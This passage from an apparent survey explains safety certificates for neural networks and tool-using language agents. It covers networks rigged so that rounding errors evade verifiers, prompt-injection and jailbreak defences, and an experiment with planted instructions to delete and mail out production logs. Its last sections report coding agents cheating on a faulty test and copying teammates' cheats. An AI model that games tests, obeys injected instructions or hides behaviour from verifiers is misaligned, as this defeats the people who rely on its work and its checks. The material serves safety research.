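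Murray then altered the networks' weights so that very large numbers cancel out near the end of the calculation. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, but on a computer the rounding errors remain after the cancellation. The digit classifier's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test pictures. For at least 24 of these, another picture within the certified radius got a different label. For similarly altered networks trained on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10, the numbers were 204 and 370, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified pictures.

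Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and hid an entirely different behaviour in a network by adding a component whose result depends on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of the additions, like the sum with 16,777,216 above. One of their networks labels 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another, run on the same graphics processor with the same software, labelled 0.11% correctly when it processed one picture at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten. An engineer might change the number of pictures processed at once just to save time.

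In tests on these networks, ten set-ups of well-known verification programs all missed both the behaviour that depends on precision and the best-hidden behaviour that depends on order. The order-dependent behaviour did not appear in any of the eight computing environments tried, but a verifier presented as covering all possible executions should have found it.

The difference between Murray's ordinary and altered networks is like that between noise and an adversary in the lane. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are tiny and point in no particular direction, but someone who chooses the weights can make them as large as necessary. The usual threat model covers an attacker who changes the picture, but not one who supplies the network. That omission is serious for a regulator, or for a customer who downloads a model and relies on its certificate. Rounding is a minor concern for a company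 that trains and runs its own classifier.

Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz certificate and adds a proven limit on how far rounding can move the network's outputs for any input in the ball. The new certifier rejected every certificate for which Murray had found a counterexample, and it still took only milliseconds per image. It lost few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of them. The limit applies to a particular number format and rounding rule, so the certificate now assumes that the computer uses them. Murray has machine-checked the theory, but the separate program that applies it has no such proof.

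Szász and colleagues expect any practical solution to need strong assumptions of this kind. A verifier could be reliable if the deployed network always performed its operations in one known order and the verifier followed the same order. Much deployed software has no fixed order, because processors divide the additions differently from run to run. *TAO* (2025) notes that engineers can force reproducible results, but that doing so slows the software considerably and takes considerable effort.

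Another approach is to verify the program that will run, rather than the mathematical network it implements. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known correct verdicts. On average, the verifiers returned the right verdict for 11% of the pieces, a wrong verdict for 3%, and no verdict for the rest.

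## What could count as a disturbance for a language model

Certificates for robots and pictures set a bound on a measurable disturbance, such as a push in newtons or a change in grey levels. A language agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment service, to carry out a user's requests. Most of its inputs are text, which has no obvious measure of size.

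### What acts on a language agent

Some disturbances come from the user, whose request can be vague, mistaken or malicious. Others come from the web pages, documents and tool outputs that the model reads during a task. These may contain accidental errors or a prompt injection, which is an instruction that someone has hidden in the material to make the model act against its user.

Other agents are another source of disturbance. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, point out that one agent can lead another to a false belief without sending any message that looks malicious. Connected software also changes, for example when a shop redesigns its checkout page. The provider may also replace the language model, and Bensalem and colleagues note that engineers must then re-estimate every probability in a certificate.

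The same instruction can also produce different plans on different runs, because language models generate text partly at random. Whether this randomness is a disturbance depends on what counts as the controller in the certificate. If the controller is a guardrail, a component that checks the model's outputs and can block them, the model is part of the plant and its randomness is a disturbance.

Few of these disturbances resemble independent noise. A user's next message depends on the agent's last answer, and a web page responds to the agent's clicks. In the lane example, the dangerous push was the one that grew with the vehicle's position, and language agents routinely face disturbances that likewise depend on the system's own state.

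### Why no distance between texts will do

An obvious first attempt is to copy the norm balls of the image certificates by certifying every text that can be reached from the original within a fixed number of word insertions, deletions or replacements.

Adding one word to the instruction "You may delete the old files" gives "You may not delete the old files", which means the opposite. "Feel free to remove anything outdated" means much the same as the original but shares no words with it, so it is six word changes away. Any ball around the original, measured in word changes, that includes this paraphrase therefore also includes the reversal and every six-word sentence, such as "Email my passwords to everyone today".

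A neural network can give a better measure of distance by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The paraphrase would then be closer to the original. But the distances would depend on what the network had learned, so the certificate would rest on the assumption that those distances were correct.

Even a perfect measure of the difference in meaning between two texts would not be enough to define a disturbance. "Forward this file to the accountant" is harmless if the user types it, but may be an attempted theft if it appears on a web page. The text is identical in both cases, so any measure of distance gives zero. The cases differ in who wrote the text and in what the agent can do about it.

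Graceful degradation is also hard to define without a distance. Bensalem and colleagues would like contracts that degrade gracefully, but this requires a way to measure how far apart two behaviours are, and they know of none that suits the meanings language models handle.

Researchers have therefore tried other disturbance models. The table sets out four.

| Disturbance model | What the set contains | What the certificate can guarantee | What lies outside |
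|---|---|---|---|
| Text edits | A harmful request with up to d added tokens | A filter that recognises the request also catches the altered version | Requests the filter does not recognise |
| Internal activations | Bounded errors in certain numbers inside the model | A safety score stays above a floor | Harmful text that the score rates as safe |
| A game over the task | Every reply or event the designer allows | The agent can still avoid failure | Replies and events the designer left out |
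| Bounded effects | Any text from an untrusted source | The text cannot add steps to the agent's plan | False content, bad requests and gaps in the rules |

### Added tokens

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By 2023, researchers knew that adding certain meaningless strings of tokens to a harmful request could make a model comply with it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a certified defence called erase-and-check.

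The procedure uses a safety filter, which labels a text as harmful or safe. The procedure deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to the last d, and runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. If the filter labels any of them harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt.

Suppose an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request. One of the shortened versions that the procedure checks is then the original request, so if the filter flags the original, the procedure also rejects the altered prompt. This proof doesn't require a distance measure, added noise or knowledge of how the filter works. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to append 20 tokens, and the procedure covers all of them with 21 checks per prompt.

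An attacker wants a harmful request to look safe and has little reason to make a safe one look harmful. The proof relies on this asymmetry, which image classifiers lack, so one flagged version of a request can be enough to judge the request harmful.

Engineers can calculate the certified detection rate without running any attack, because it equals the filter's detection rate on unaltered requests. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% on 520 harmful requests with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with a small classifier trained for the task. The certificate does not cover the 8% of requests that Llama 2 missed when nothing had been added to them.

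If the attacker can insert tokens elsewhere, the procedure has to try more deletions. The table gives the number of checks for an input of 100 tokens and d = 20.

| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Anywhere, scattered | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Checking for scattered tokens is impractical beyond very small d. With the small classifier, Kumar and colleagues' procedure took an average of 0.3 seconds per prompt for two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for six. More checks also make false alarms more likely. Both filters labelled at least 97% of safe prompts correctly when the procedure deleted only from the end. When it tried deleting blocks from anywhere in the prompt, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster than the small classifier's, probably because the classifier's training had included shortened versions of safe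 prompts.

The certificate covers only additions. If the attacker rewords the request, deleting text cannot restore the original, and the procedure catches the new wording only if the filter recognises it. Kumar and colleagues left changes to the request itself to future work.

The certificate also doesn't help much against prompt injection, where the harm is in the text added to a user's harmless request. Deleting that text leaves nothing to flag. The filter may detect the hidden instruction, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

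### Certificates that assume something about the attack

SmoothLLM, a related defence, makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's responses are harmful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its certificate, which assumes that the added string is "k-unstable", meaning the attack fails whenever at least k of the string's characters change.

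Suppose the prompt has 200 characters, half of them in the added string, and the defender changes 20 characters in each copy. If defeating the attack takes at least k = 5 changes to the string, more than 99% of copies have enough, and the vote is almost certain to come out safe. If k is 15, fewer than 2% do, and the certificate guarantees practically nothing. The two cases differ only in the added string, which the attacker chooses.

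*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption that an attack always fails after at least k changes, and allows it to succeed with a probability of up to ε. In an example with k = 5 and a vote among 11 copies, the guaranteed probability of a safe outcome is about 99% for ε = 0.2 and 24% for ε = 0.6. The new assumption is more believable, because few attacks fail every time. But a defender can estimate ε only from existing attacks, and the next one may have a different value.

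All these certificates assume that an attack is a compact addition that deletion or random changes can neutralise. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six defences, including erase-and-check and SmoothLLM, against attacks without that property. They traced each defence's failures to an assumption that no longer held.

### Barriers inside the model

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers revise in turn. Distances between activations are easy to calculate, so barrier functions can apply to activations almost as they do to a robot's position and speed.

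*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* treats a language model's layers as time steps. Its barrier h is a fixed threshold minus a toxicity score for the last token. The filter keeps h above a margin by adjusting the first token's activations. The disturbance set contains errors of size up to δ in that adjustment.

The guarantee weakens gradually as δ grows, up to a limit. In the paper's simulation, the filter aims for h = 0.3, and h must not fall below 0.1. If h starts high enough and one unit of error changes the quantity that the filter controls by at most one unit, h stays above 0.27 for δ = 0.05 and above 0.22 for δ = 0.1. The guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.185 at δ = 0.117, and the theorem guarantees no minimum for larger δ.

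The set does not include new messages or web pages. The prompt determines h's initial value and rate of change, and the theorem applies only if both meet certain conditions.

The simulated model had two tokens moving on a circle. In 150 runs without disturbances, h never crossed the toxicity threshold, but it fell below the margin in 1.3% of them. A plausible reason is that the program updates the filter at intervals, while the proof assumes continuous updates. Under adversarial disturbances of up to 0.1, h crossed the threshold in 55% of runs with an ordinary barrier filter, compared with 18% with the new filter. The paper makes no claims about deployed language models, which work in discrete layers and sample words at random.

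In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) learn barriers from examples and apply them to real models. They record the activations in one layer while a model processes safe and unsafe responses, then train a small neural network b to be positive on activations from safe responses and negative on those from unsafe responses. Every token in an unsafe response counts as unsafe in training, including ordinary words such as "the". While the model writes, the filter checks b at each token and, if b is negative, replaces the activations with nearby ones that satisfy the barrier condition.

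The theorem guarantees only a gradual recovery in b. At the strength used in the main tests, 0.01, a state with b = −1 needs b to rise by only 0.01 before the next token, so it may stay on the unsafe side for many tokens. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on b capturing the intended safety property, and that they have no worst-case guarantee for the text itself.

The filter performed better in tests than one would expect from the theorem. On four models with up to 9 billion parameters, the average success rate of nine standard attacks was between 6% and 51% without the filter and at most 1.3% with it. The training data came from the same nine attacks, but with different harmful requests. Attacks adapted to the defended models still succeeded in 2% to 53% of cases.

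Stronger steering reduces performance, much as a larger disturbance set does. When Tran and colleagues raised the strength from 0.01 to 1 on the smallest model, refusals of harmless requests rose from 29% to 77%, and the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%. At the lower setting, the models kept their general knowledge, but the smallest model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 25% without the filter to 13% with it, although Tran and colleagues describe the models' abilities as preserved.

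### A game over the whole task

Both kinds of barrier judge text or activations, but a harmless sentence can lead to harm several steps later. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) instead defines failure by its consequences, such as a collision or an overspent budget. Fisac, who worked on the quadrotor experiments, is a co-author, and the paper's guardrail uses a similar value V, the smallest margin from failure the agent will have if it acts as well as possible from now on.

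In one of their tasks, an online shopping agent has to bring a cart below $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. Suppose the cart holds five items at $15 and five at $9, a total of $120. Removing the five expensive items leaves $45, so the best final clearance, V, is $5. If the agent removes a $9 item first, the total falls to $111, but the lowest total it can reach with its four remaining removals is $51. V has dropped to −1, and the agent can no longer complete the task. A guardrail that judges each action by its immediate effect would approve that first removal because it lowers the total.

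The guardrail is a small language model that learns V and a fallback action for each situation from simulated outcomes. In a test with eight starting carts, which is too few to establish much, it kept seven within budget. The much larger GPT-4o also kept seven within budget, and a plain model with 8 billion parameters kept five.

In the more informative driving experiments, the agent reads a text description of the road and obstacles, then chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. When the guardrail drove by itself, it reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a controller that received exact positions instead of text. The best general-purpose model tested, GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, reached it safely in 40%, though current models may do much better.

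Most guardrails for language models can only refuse, which does not help when a car is already heading for an obstacle. Pandya and colleagues found that adding a fallback to a monitor that predicted only the next step brought little improvement, because the monitor often intervened too late. Their own monitor, trained together with its fallback, did better but was still overconfident. It detected only 56% of the actions from which the fallback could not recover.

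In a third experiment, the agent could only give advice, and another language model played the human driver. The guardrail received the correct manoeuvre and had to persuade the driver to carry it out. Safe arrivals rose from 45% to 64%, and from 26% to 42% with a driver who listened only to urgent warnings. The driver's reluctance is a disturbance, and the guardrail learned to phrase its advice to account for it.

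V averages over whatever the simulator produces next, assuming the agent takes the best actions. It has no opponent, so none of this is strictly a game, and the simulator is the disturbance model, as in domain randomisation. Pandya and colleagues name the need for reliable simulators as a limitation.

Adding an opponent only requires computing V from the worst reply at each step instead of the average. Deciding which replies to allow is harder. If the shop can raise prices without limit after the agent's last removal, every cart is unsafe and none can be certified. If it can add at most $4 to the total, the agent can still finish at $49. The useful assumption is a limit on how much the shop can change the bill, regardless of the text on its pages.

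### Any text, limited effects

That idea leads to a disturbance model that places no restriction on text. The CaMeL system (Debenedetti et al., 2025) treats the user's request as trusted instructions and the material the agent reads while carrying it out as untrusted data.

If an agent makes its plan only from the request "Find the meeting date in Anna's email and add it to my calendar", the plan has two steps, reading a date and creating a calendar entry. No wording in the email can add a third step, such as sending a file to a stranger, as long as the software around the model keeps the email's text from changing the plan. This guarantee doesn't require a measure of distance between texts or a filter that recognises attacks, and it doesn't depend on how well the model resists manipulation.

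The date still comes from the email and may be false. A limited effect can also be expensive. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the agent takes the amount and account number from it, and one wrong value can lose the money without any extra step. The designer therefore also needs rules about which data may be used in which actions. When the rules don't settle whether to allow an action, the user has to decide, and a user who sees many approval requests may stop reading them.

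Separation also rules out some useful tasks. An agent cannot plan "Do whatever Anna's email asks" before reading the email, because the steps are in the untrusted text. It has to decline, ask the user to confirm each step, or trust the email and give up the guarantee. A malicious or careless request from the user is outside the disturbance set, because the agent bases the whole plan on that request.

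### Three layers of assumptions

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can make an agent safe, and propose three layers, each of which guarantees what the next one assumes. Under each layer's contract, its guarantee holds with a stated probability if its assumption holds. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot in a care home to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18.

The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It assumes the request comes from an authorised person and guarantees that the plan follows the request and the home's rules. For example, it would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours.

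The operational layer checks whether the robot is inside its operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system may run. Among these conditions, Bensalem and colleagues include the physical surroundings, the sensors and visibility, the context (such as the time of day), the rules on authorisation, and social norms such as privacy. This layer blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. It can also limit which tools the agent may use or how long it may act before the next checkpoint.

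The functional layer assumes that the robot is inside this domain and within the speed limit. It controls the robot's motion, for instance with a control barrier function, and stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all of them hold is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

even if the layers' failures are related. With the paper's illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, this is 0.77. A second formula adds the probabilities that two layers fail together, and the paper presents the result as a better lower bound. It is actually an upper bound, because it counts runs in which all three layers fail as safe. In the worked example it gives 0.830, while the exact formula gives 0.826. A fourth formula, also exact, gives 0.857 for the same quantity, so the illustrative inputs contradict one another.

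Real inputs would be hard to obtain. The steps of an agent's run depend on one another, so standard methods for estimating probabilities from independent samples don't apply. The 0.90 value for the operational layer also assumes nobody is attacking it. Bensalem and colleagues cite results in which language models without a dedicated checker missed 12% of ordinary requests outside their domain and 71% of adversarially altered ones. A layer that missed 71% would lower the guaranteed probability from 0.77 to 0.16.

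### Could fewer layers be enough?

Bensalem and colleagues base their case for three layers on when information becomes available. The request is available before the agent acts, the state of the world only after the agent has looked, and the agent's own motion only while it is moving. From this they derive the proposition that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages must either break one of their requirements or "implicitly reconstruct the three-stage structure".

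The second alternative makes the proposition nearly true by definition, which removes most of its force. A single program that checks the plan, then the surroundings, then the motion would seem to be a counterexample, but under this alternative it counts as three layers with hidden boundaries. A reasonable argument about auditing remains. If the boundaries are explicit, an inspector can test each stage separately and find the weak one.

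One of the requirements also excludes too much, because it is based on the claim that nobody can usefully certify motion in advance. Before the vehicle moves, the lane certificate already covers every path it can take, and it still lets the vehicle use the whole lane. On the road, we only need to check that the wind and the steering match the assumptions. The argument for the requirement is that a simulation may be wrong and a worst-case bound would be too conservative to be practical. Worst-case bounds are often too conservative, but that depends on the system, not on the order in which information arrives.

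The importance of each layer also depends on the agent. An agent that only manages a calendar has no motion to control, so it would have little use for the third layer.

Three layers are not always enough. The operational layer relies on an estimate of the state of the world, and no earlier layer guarantees that the estimate is right. Bensalem and colleagues also acknowledge that their design does not cover messages between agents, because the user layer checks one human's request but not what other agents send later. They propose adding a layer that would trace each incoming instruction to a verified person.

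## A certified filter for a tool-using language agent

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) certify a filter between a language model and its tools. They treat the model as an unknown controller and the software it acts on, such as a file system, as the plant. The certificate is an upper limit on the probability that the agent causes irreversible harm, such as deleting a database, within a task of at most T tool calls. It holds for any model behind the filter, so a new model does not require a new calculation. Bensalem and colleagues, by contrast, expect engineers to re-estimate every probability in an agent's certificate whenever the provider replaces the model.

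### A transcript reduced to a few facts

A language model chooses each action based on its whole transcript (every prompt, tool call and reply so far). There are far too many possible transcripts for a filter to have a rule for each, so an engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as "the agent can write to files" or "the agent is in a protected directory". The state records which of these facts are true, so four facts give at most 16 states. Tool calls also fall into a small number of types. One of these, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a person.

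For each state, the filter lists the types of call it permits, always including HALT. If the model proposes anything else, the filter can halt the task, or block the call and ask the model again.

The proof needs five assumptions:

- The facts are sufficient. Once the current facts and the action are known, the rest of the transcript says nothing more about the next state.
- Harm is permanent.
- Stopping is always safe, unless harm has already happened.
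- The environment responds to the action and the state, and ignores which model chose the action.
- The engineer has listed every possible outcome of each action in each state. The probabilities can be unknown.

None of these limits what the model reads or how it chooses calls. A prompt injection changes which calls the model proposes, but the certificate covers every sequence of permitted calls, including the most harmful one. As with CaMeL, the disturbance set therefore allows any text, and the restrictions apply to what the tools can do.

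### Learning the probabilities from logs

Agents usually keep logs of their actions and the results, which show how often each outcome followed each action. But simple averages from these logs can be misleading, because earlier results affect what the agent tries next. Suppose an agent retries a tool until it works and then never uses it again. If the tool fails 10% of the time, the share of failures in each log will average about 5% across many such logs.

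Before looking at the data, Baheri and Wei therefore decide how many observations to use for each combination of state and action, which they call a row. They use exactly that many from the start of the log and discard the rest. If a row has too few observations, they treat its probabilities as completely unknown.

Each of the other rows gets a confidence set, which contains all the probabilities that the data leave plausible. To measure how far one set of probabilities is from another, add up the absolute differences. With n observations, k listed outcomes and R rows, the confidence set extends to a distance of

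β = √((2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ))

from the logged shares. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true probabilities lie inside the confidence sets of all rows at once. For 672 observations, 3 outcomes, 200 rows and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(24,000), or 10.1, and β is √(20.2/672), or about 0.17.

A radius of 0.17 allows about 0.087 of probability to move from one outcome to another, because the radius counts both the decrease and the increase. Suppose that in the logs an action works as intended 84% of the time and goes wrong in each of two ways 8% of the time. If one of those ways is dangerous, the certificate allows for it to happen up to 16.7% of the time. Halving the radius requires four times as many observations.

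### The worst controller and the worst probabilities

Let V₀ be 1 in a harmful state and 0 in any other. The certified risk of harm within k more calls is then

V_k(s) = max over permitted a of max over p in C(s,a) of Σ p(s′)V_{k−1}(s′),

where C(s,a) is the confidence set for action a in state s. In a robust Markov decision process, the controller works against the adversary that picks the probabilities. Here, both maxima are on the side of harm, because the model behind the filter may itself be malicious.

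For example, with the radius above, an action that caused harm in 1% of its logged uses would be treated as causing harm in 9.7%. If a controller could repeat the action for 16 steps, the certified risk would be 80%. A filter with a 10% risk budget therefore has to forbid the action or keep the agent out of states where it is available.

If an action never appears in the logs, the worst-case distribution can assign all its probability to any outcome listed for that action. The filter therefore treats an unseen action as certain to cause harm if any of its listed outcomes is harmful, and can permit it if all of them are harmless. For example, the filter can treat deleting a production database as dangerous without a logged deletion, but only if someone has recognized that deletion could cause harm and listed that outcome.

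A filter that permits only HALT has a certified risk of zero, so some filter always meets the budget. To find a more useful one, Baheri and Wei start with every action permitted and remove actions one at a time until the certified risk is low enough. They prefer to remove actions that the task rarely needs and whose removal reduces the risk a lot, and they try to keep the goal reachable. They can use the same logs to design and certify the filter, because the confidence sets do not depend on the choice of filter.

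### A grid where the answer is known

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid whose middle nine cells are unsafe. An agent has 16 moves to get from one corner to the opposite one, and each move slips with probability 0.16. Because they had built the grid, they could calculate the true worst-case risk and compare it with the certificate.

Without a filter, the worst controller reaches an unsafe cell almost every time. A filter built from 12,000 logged episodes, with a budget of 0.10, had a certified risk of 0.072. Its true worst-case risk was 0.009, and an adversary that always made the most dangerous permitted move reached an unsafe cell in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes. The certified risk is eight times the true value because the calculation uses the worst plausible probabilities in every row at once. Using 120,000 episodes to certify the same filter lowered the certified risk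 to 0.023.

The filter forbade about half of all combinations of state and action. If it could have used every observation instead of discarding the surplus, it would have forbidden only a quarter.

The 95% confidence refers to the random draw of the logs, so they also repeated the whole procedure with 100 independent sets of logs, using 2,500 episodes and then 12,000. The true risk was below both the certificate and the budget every time. The average true risk was 0.002 with 2,500 episodes and 0.008 with 12,000, because more data makes the confidence sets smaller and the filter then permits more.

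### A file system and seven controllers

The second environment imitates a file system in which the agent can read, write, delete and send files and change access permissions. Its task is to get confirmation and then change a file in a protected production directory. It does harm if it gives itself access to that directory before getting confirmation and then writes or deletes there, or if it deletes something elsewhere and then sends a message. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that did neither, so they contained no examples of harm.

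The table compares five filters built from these logs, averaged over 200 repetitions.

| How the filter uses the logs | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary | Combinations forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the logged shares as exact | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Certifies the scripted agent only | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Forbids whatever occurred fewer than ten times | no certificate | 0.00 | 80.2% |
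| Bayesian estimate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Confidence sets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

The filter that treated the logged shares as exact gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero. It therefore certified zero risk and blocked nothing, and an adversary then caused harm in every repetition. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that filters based on single estimates can violate safety. The certificate is true for the scripted agent, which never takes a harmful route, but it gives no assurance once another controller takes over.

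Even after 4,000 observations, a confidence set still allows a probability of about 3% for a listed outcome that never occurred. A certified risk of 0.00 therefore suggests that the listed outcomes give the permitted actions practically no way to cause harm. In this environment, the filter's safety comes mainly from the engineer's list of outcomes rather than the estimated probabilities.

Baheri and Wei then tested the scripted agent and six versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight language models, with the same filter, without recalculating it. Each of the seven controllers ran 150 episodes. In 39 of these, the first file the agent read contained a prompt injection with instructions to delete the production logs and mail them out. When the filter blocked a call, it queried the model again, and it halted the task after blocking four calls in a row.

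With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes had an unsafe outcome. Without it, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, was unsafe in 20.7% of its episodes, and only under attack. For this model, the filter blocked just the 39 deletions that the injections had prompted, and the task completion rate stayed at 55.3%. The 3-billion-parameter model's completion rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. It tended to change its permissions too early, and when the filter blocked this, it went back and got the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model, when run without randomness, always began with a forbidden call and never completed the task.

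These models are small and old, but the adversary in the table is a harder test than any of them. A more important limitation is that Baheri and Wei wrote both environments, and designed them so that stopping was safe and the lists of outcomes were complete. An engineer who uses real software has to find out whether both conditions hold there.

### Missing and misread facts

Suppose the facts leave something out, so that two transcripts with the same facts can lead to different probabilities for the next state. Let η be the largest such difference, measured on the same scale as the radius. Baheri and Wei prove that the true risk then exceeds the certificate by at most Tη/2, as long as the lists of outcomes remain complete.

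They measured an η of 0.08 in the file system. With T = 10, the allowance is 0.4, eight times the whole risk budget of 0.05. But 0.08 is within sampling noise, since they still got values of up to about 0.20 after shuffling the data to remove any real dependence. On the grid, the true η is zero by design, but they measured 0.14. With 16 steps, that gives an allowance of 1.12, which is greater than the maximum possible probability of 1.

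The allowance stays within 0.05 only if η is at most 0.01. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so reducing it from 0.20 to 0.01 would take roughly 400 times as much data.

The allowance is probably far too pessimistic for the file system, though. A sharper calculation repeats the recursion with every radius enlarged by η. If the permitted actions have no listed route to harm, the calculated risk is still zero, however large η is. In that case, a missing fact is dangerous only if it makes an unlisted outcome possible.

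Baheri and Wei look for missing facts by checking whether the previous state helps predict the next one, which it should not do if the facts are sufficient. For each row with enough data, they compare what followed different previous states. They found no dependence on the previous state in any of 160 rows on the grid or 15 rows in the file system. When they deleted the fact that records whether the agent has confirmation, the test detected a dependence in 4 of the 7 rows it could check.

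The test can therefore refute a set of facts but never confirm one. It looks back only one step, so it could easily miss a service that stops working after the hundredth call. It also cannot check actions that are missing from the logs. Looking further back quickly uses up the data. Adding the previous action left no row on the grid with enough observations to test. An engineer who adds a fact after a failed test needs fresh logs for the certificate, because the proof assumes that the facts did not depend on the data.

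Even a sufficient set of facts is useful only if the filter reads them correctly. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theory of what such filters can guarantee, gives the example of an assistant that must not email personal data to unapproved recipients. Software can check exactly whether a recipient is on a list or whether payments have reached a cap. Deciding whether a message contains personal data takes judgement, and the program that does this will sometimes be wrong. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) offers a guarantee for agents that misread their state, but it requires the true pattern of errors to lie in an assumed set, which is another disturbance model that has to be right.

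### Harm that the definition leaves out

Treating harm as permanent is cautious. If a backup can restore a deleted file, the certificate only overstates the risk. Classifying permanent harm as reversible is the more serious mistake.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that sends a supplier an offer and later withdraws it. The withdrawal works, but by then the supplier has acted on the offer, and the agent cannot undo that. A filter that classifies offers as reversible would never count this as harm.

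Harm can also occur after the certified task ends. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks that plant false information in an assistant's long-term memory to affect a later session. The first task can end safely, but the next one then starts from a state that the facts may not describe. Even without such an attack, risk accumulates because the guarantee covers each task separately. A budget of 5% per task permits a 64% chance of at least one harmful outcome in 20 independent tasks.

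### When stopping does harm

Trofimov and Novikov also give an example in which stopping is costly. An agent has €1,500 for a trip and, to save time, books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Each call is valid and both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but it loses the €900 because the flight is non-refundable.

Stopping an agent can be more dangerous than letting it continue. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves to fetch a parcel. If a filter halts the robot at the front door, the stove stays on. Blocking a call and asking the model for another doesn't help either. The certificate assumes that a blocked call leaves the state unchanged, but the pot keeps boiling while the model generates the next call.

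An engineer could treat HALT like any other action and list its harmful outcomes. The recursion would still work, but the filter that permits only HALT would no longer have a certified risk of zero, and there might be no filter that met the budget.

### Environments that respond to the model

A file system deletes a file the same way whichever model gives the command, but a website may respond differently depending on which program requests the page. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from popular websites twice, once as an ordinary browser and once as ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's agent uses. The page was the same on 74% of sites and different on 5%, and 21% refused the request.

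Most refusals depended on whether the visitor could prove its name. Anthropic has a service that requests pages under the name Claude-User from a published address. It received 77% of the pages that were denied to a copy using the same name. A company that changes the model but keeps the name and address may therefore get the same pages as before. If it switches to another vendor's agent, it may not, and probabilities estimated from its old logs would then be wrong.

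The assumption is weakest when the environment contains other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fool a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if, for example, its program returned the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

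Working alone, agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' programs, each labeled with whether the automatic tests had accepted it. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Over three rounds, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30%. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

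How often agents cheat also depends on the model. With gpt-5.6-luna, 44% of agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheat and 96% when it held one. With gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that cheating can spread even from small open-weight models to stronger ones. Vaid notes that in their experiments an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A model that behaves well in one setting may therefore not do so in another.

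Suppose a company runs a team of coding agents on one model, with a certified filter in front of each agent, and then replaces the model for the whole team. The certificate covers each agent's new controller but not its new teammates. If the logs came from a team that never cheated, the estimated probability that a teammate copies a cheat would be close to zero, while the actual probability with gpt-5.6-luna could be 96%.

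Teammates also make it hard to choose sufficient facts. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent posted a warning about the cheat. After the warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, and 20% cheated if it had no label. Facts that included the cheat and the warning but not the label would not distinguish these two cases. The resulting η is 1.24, which adds 0.62 to the allowance for every step. The number of warnings mattered too. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

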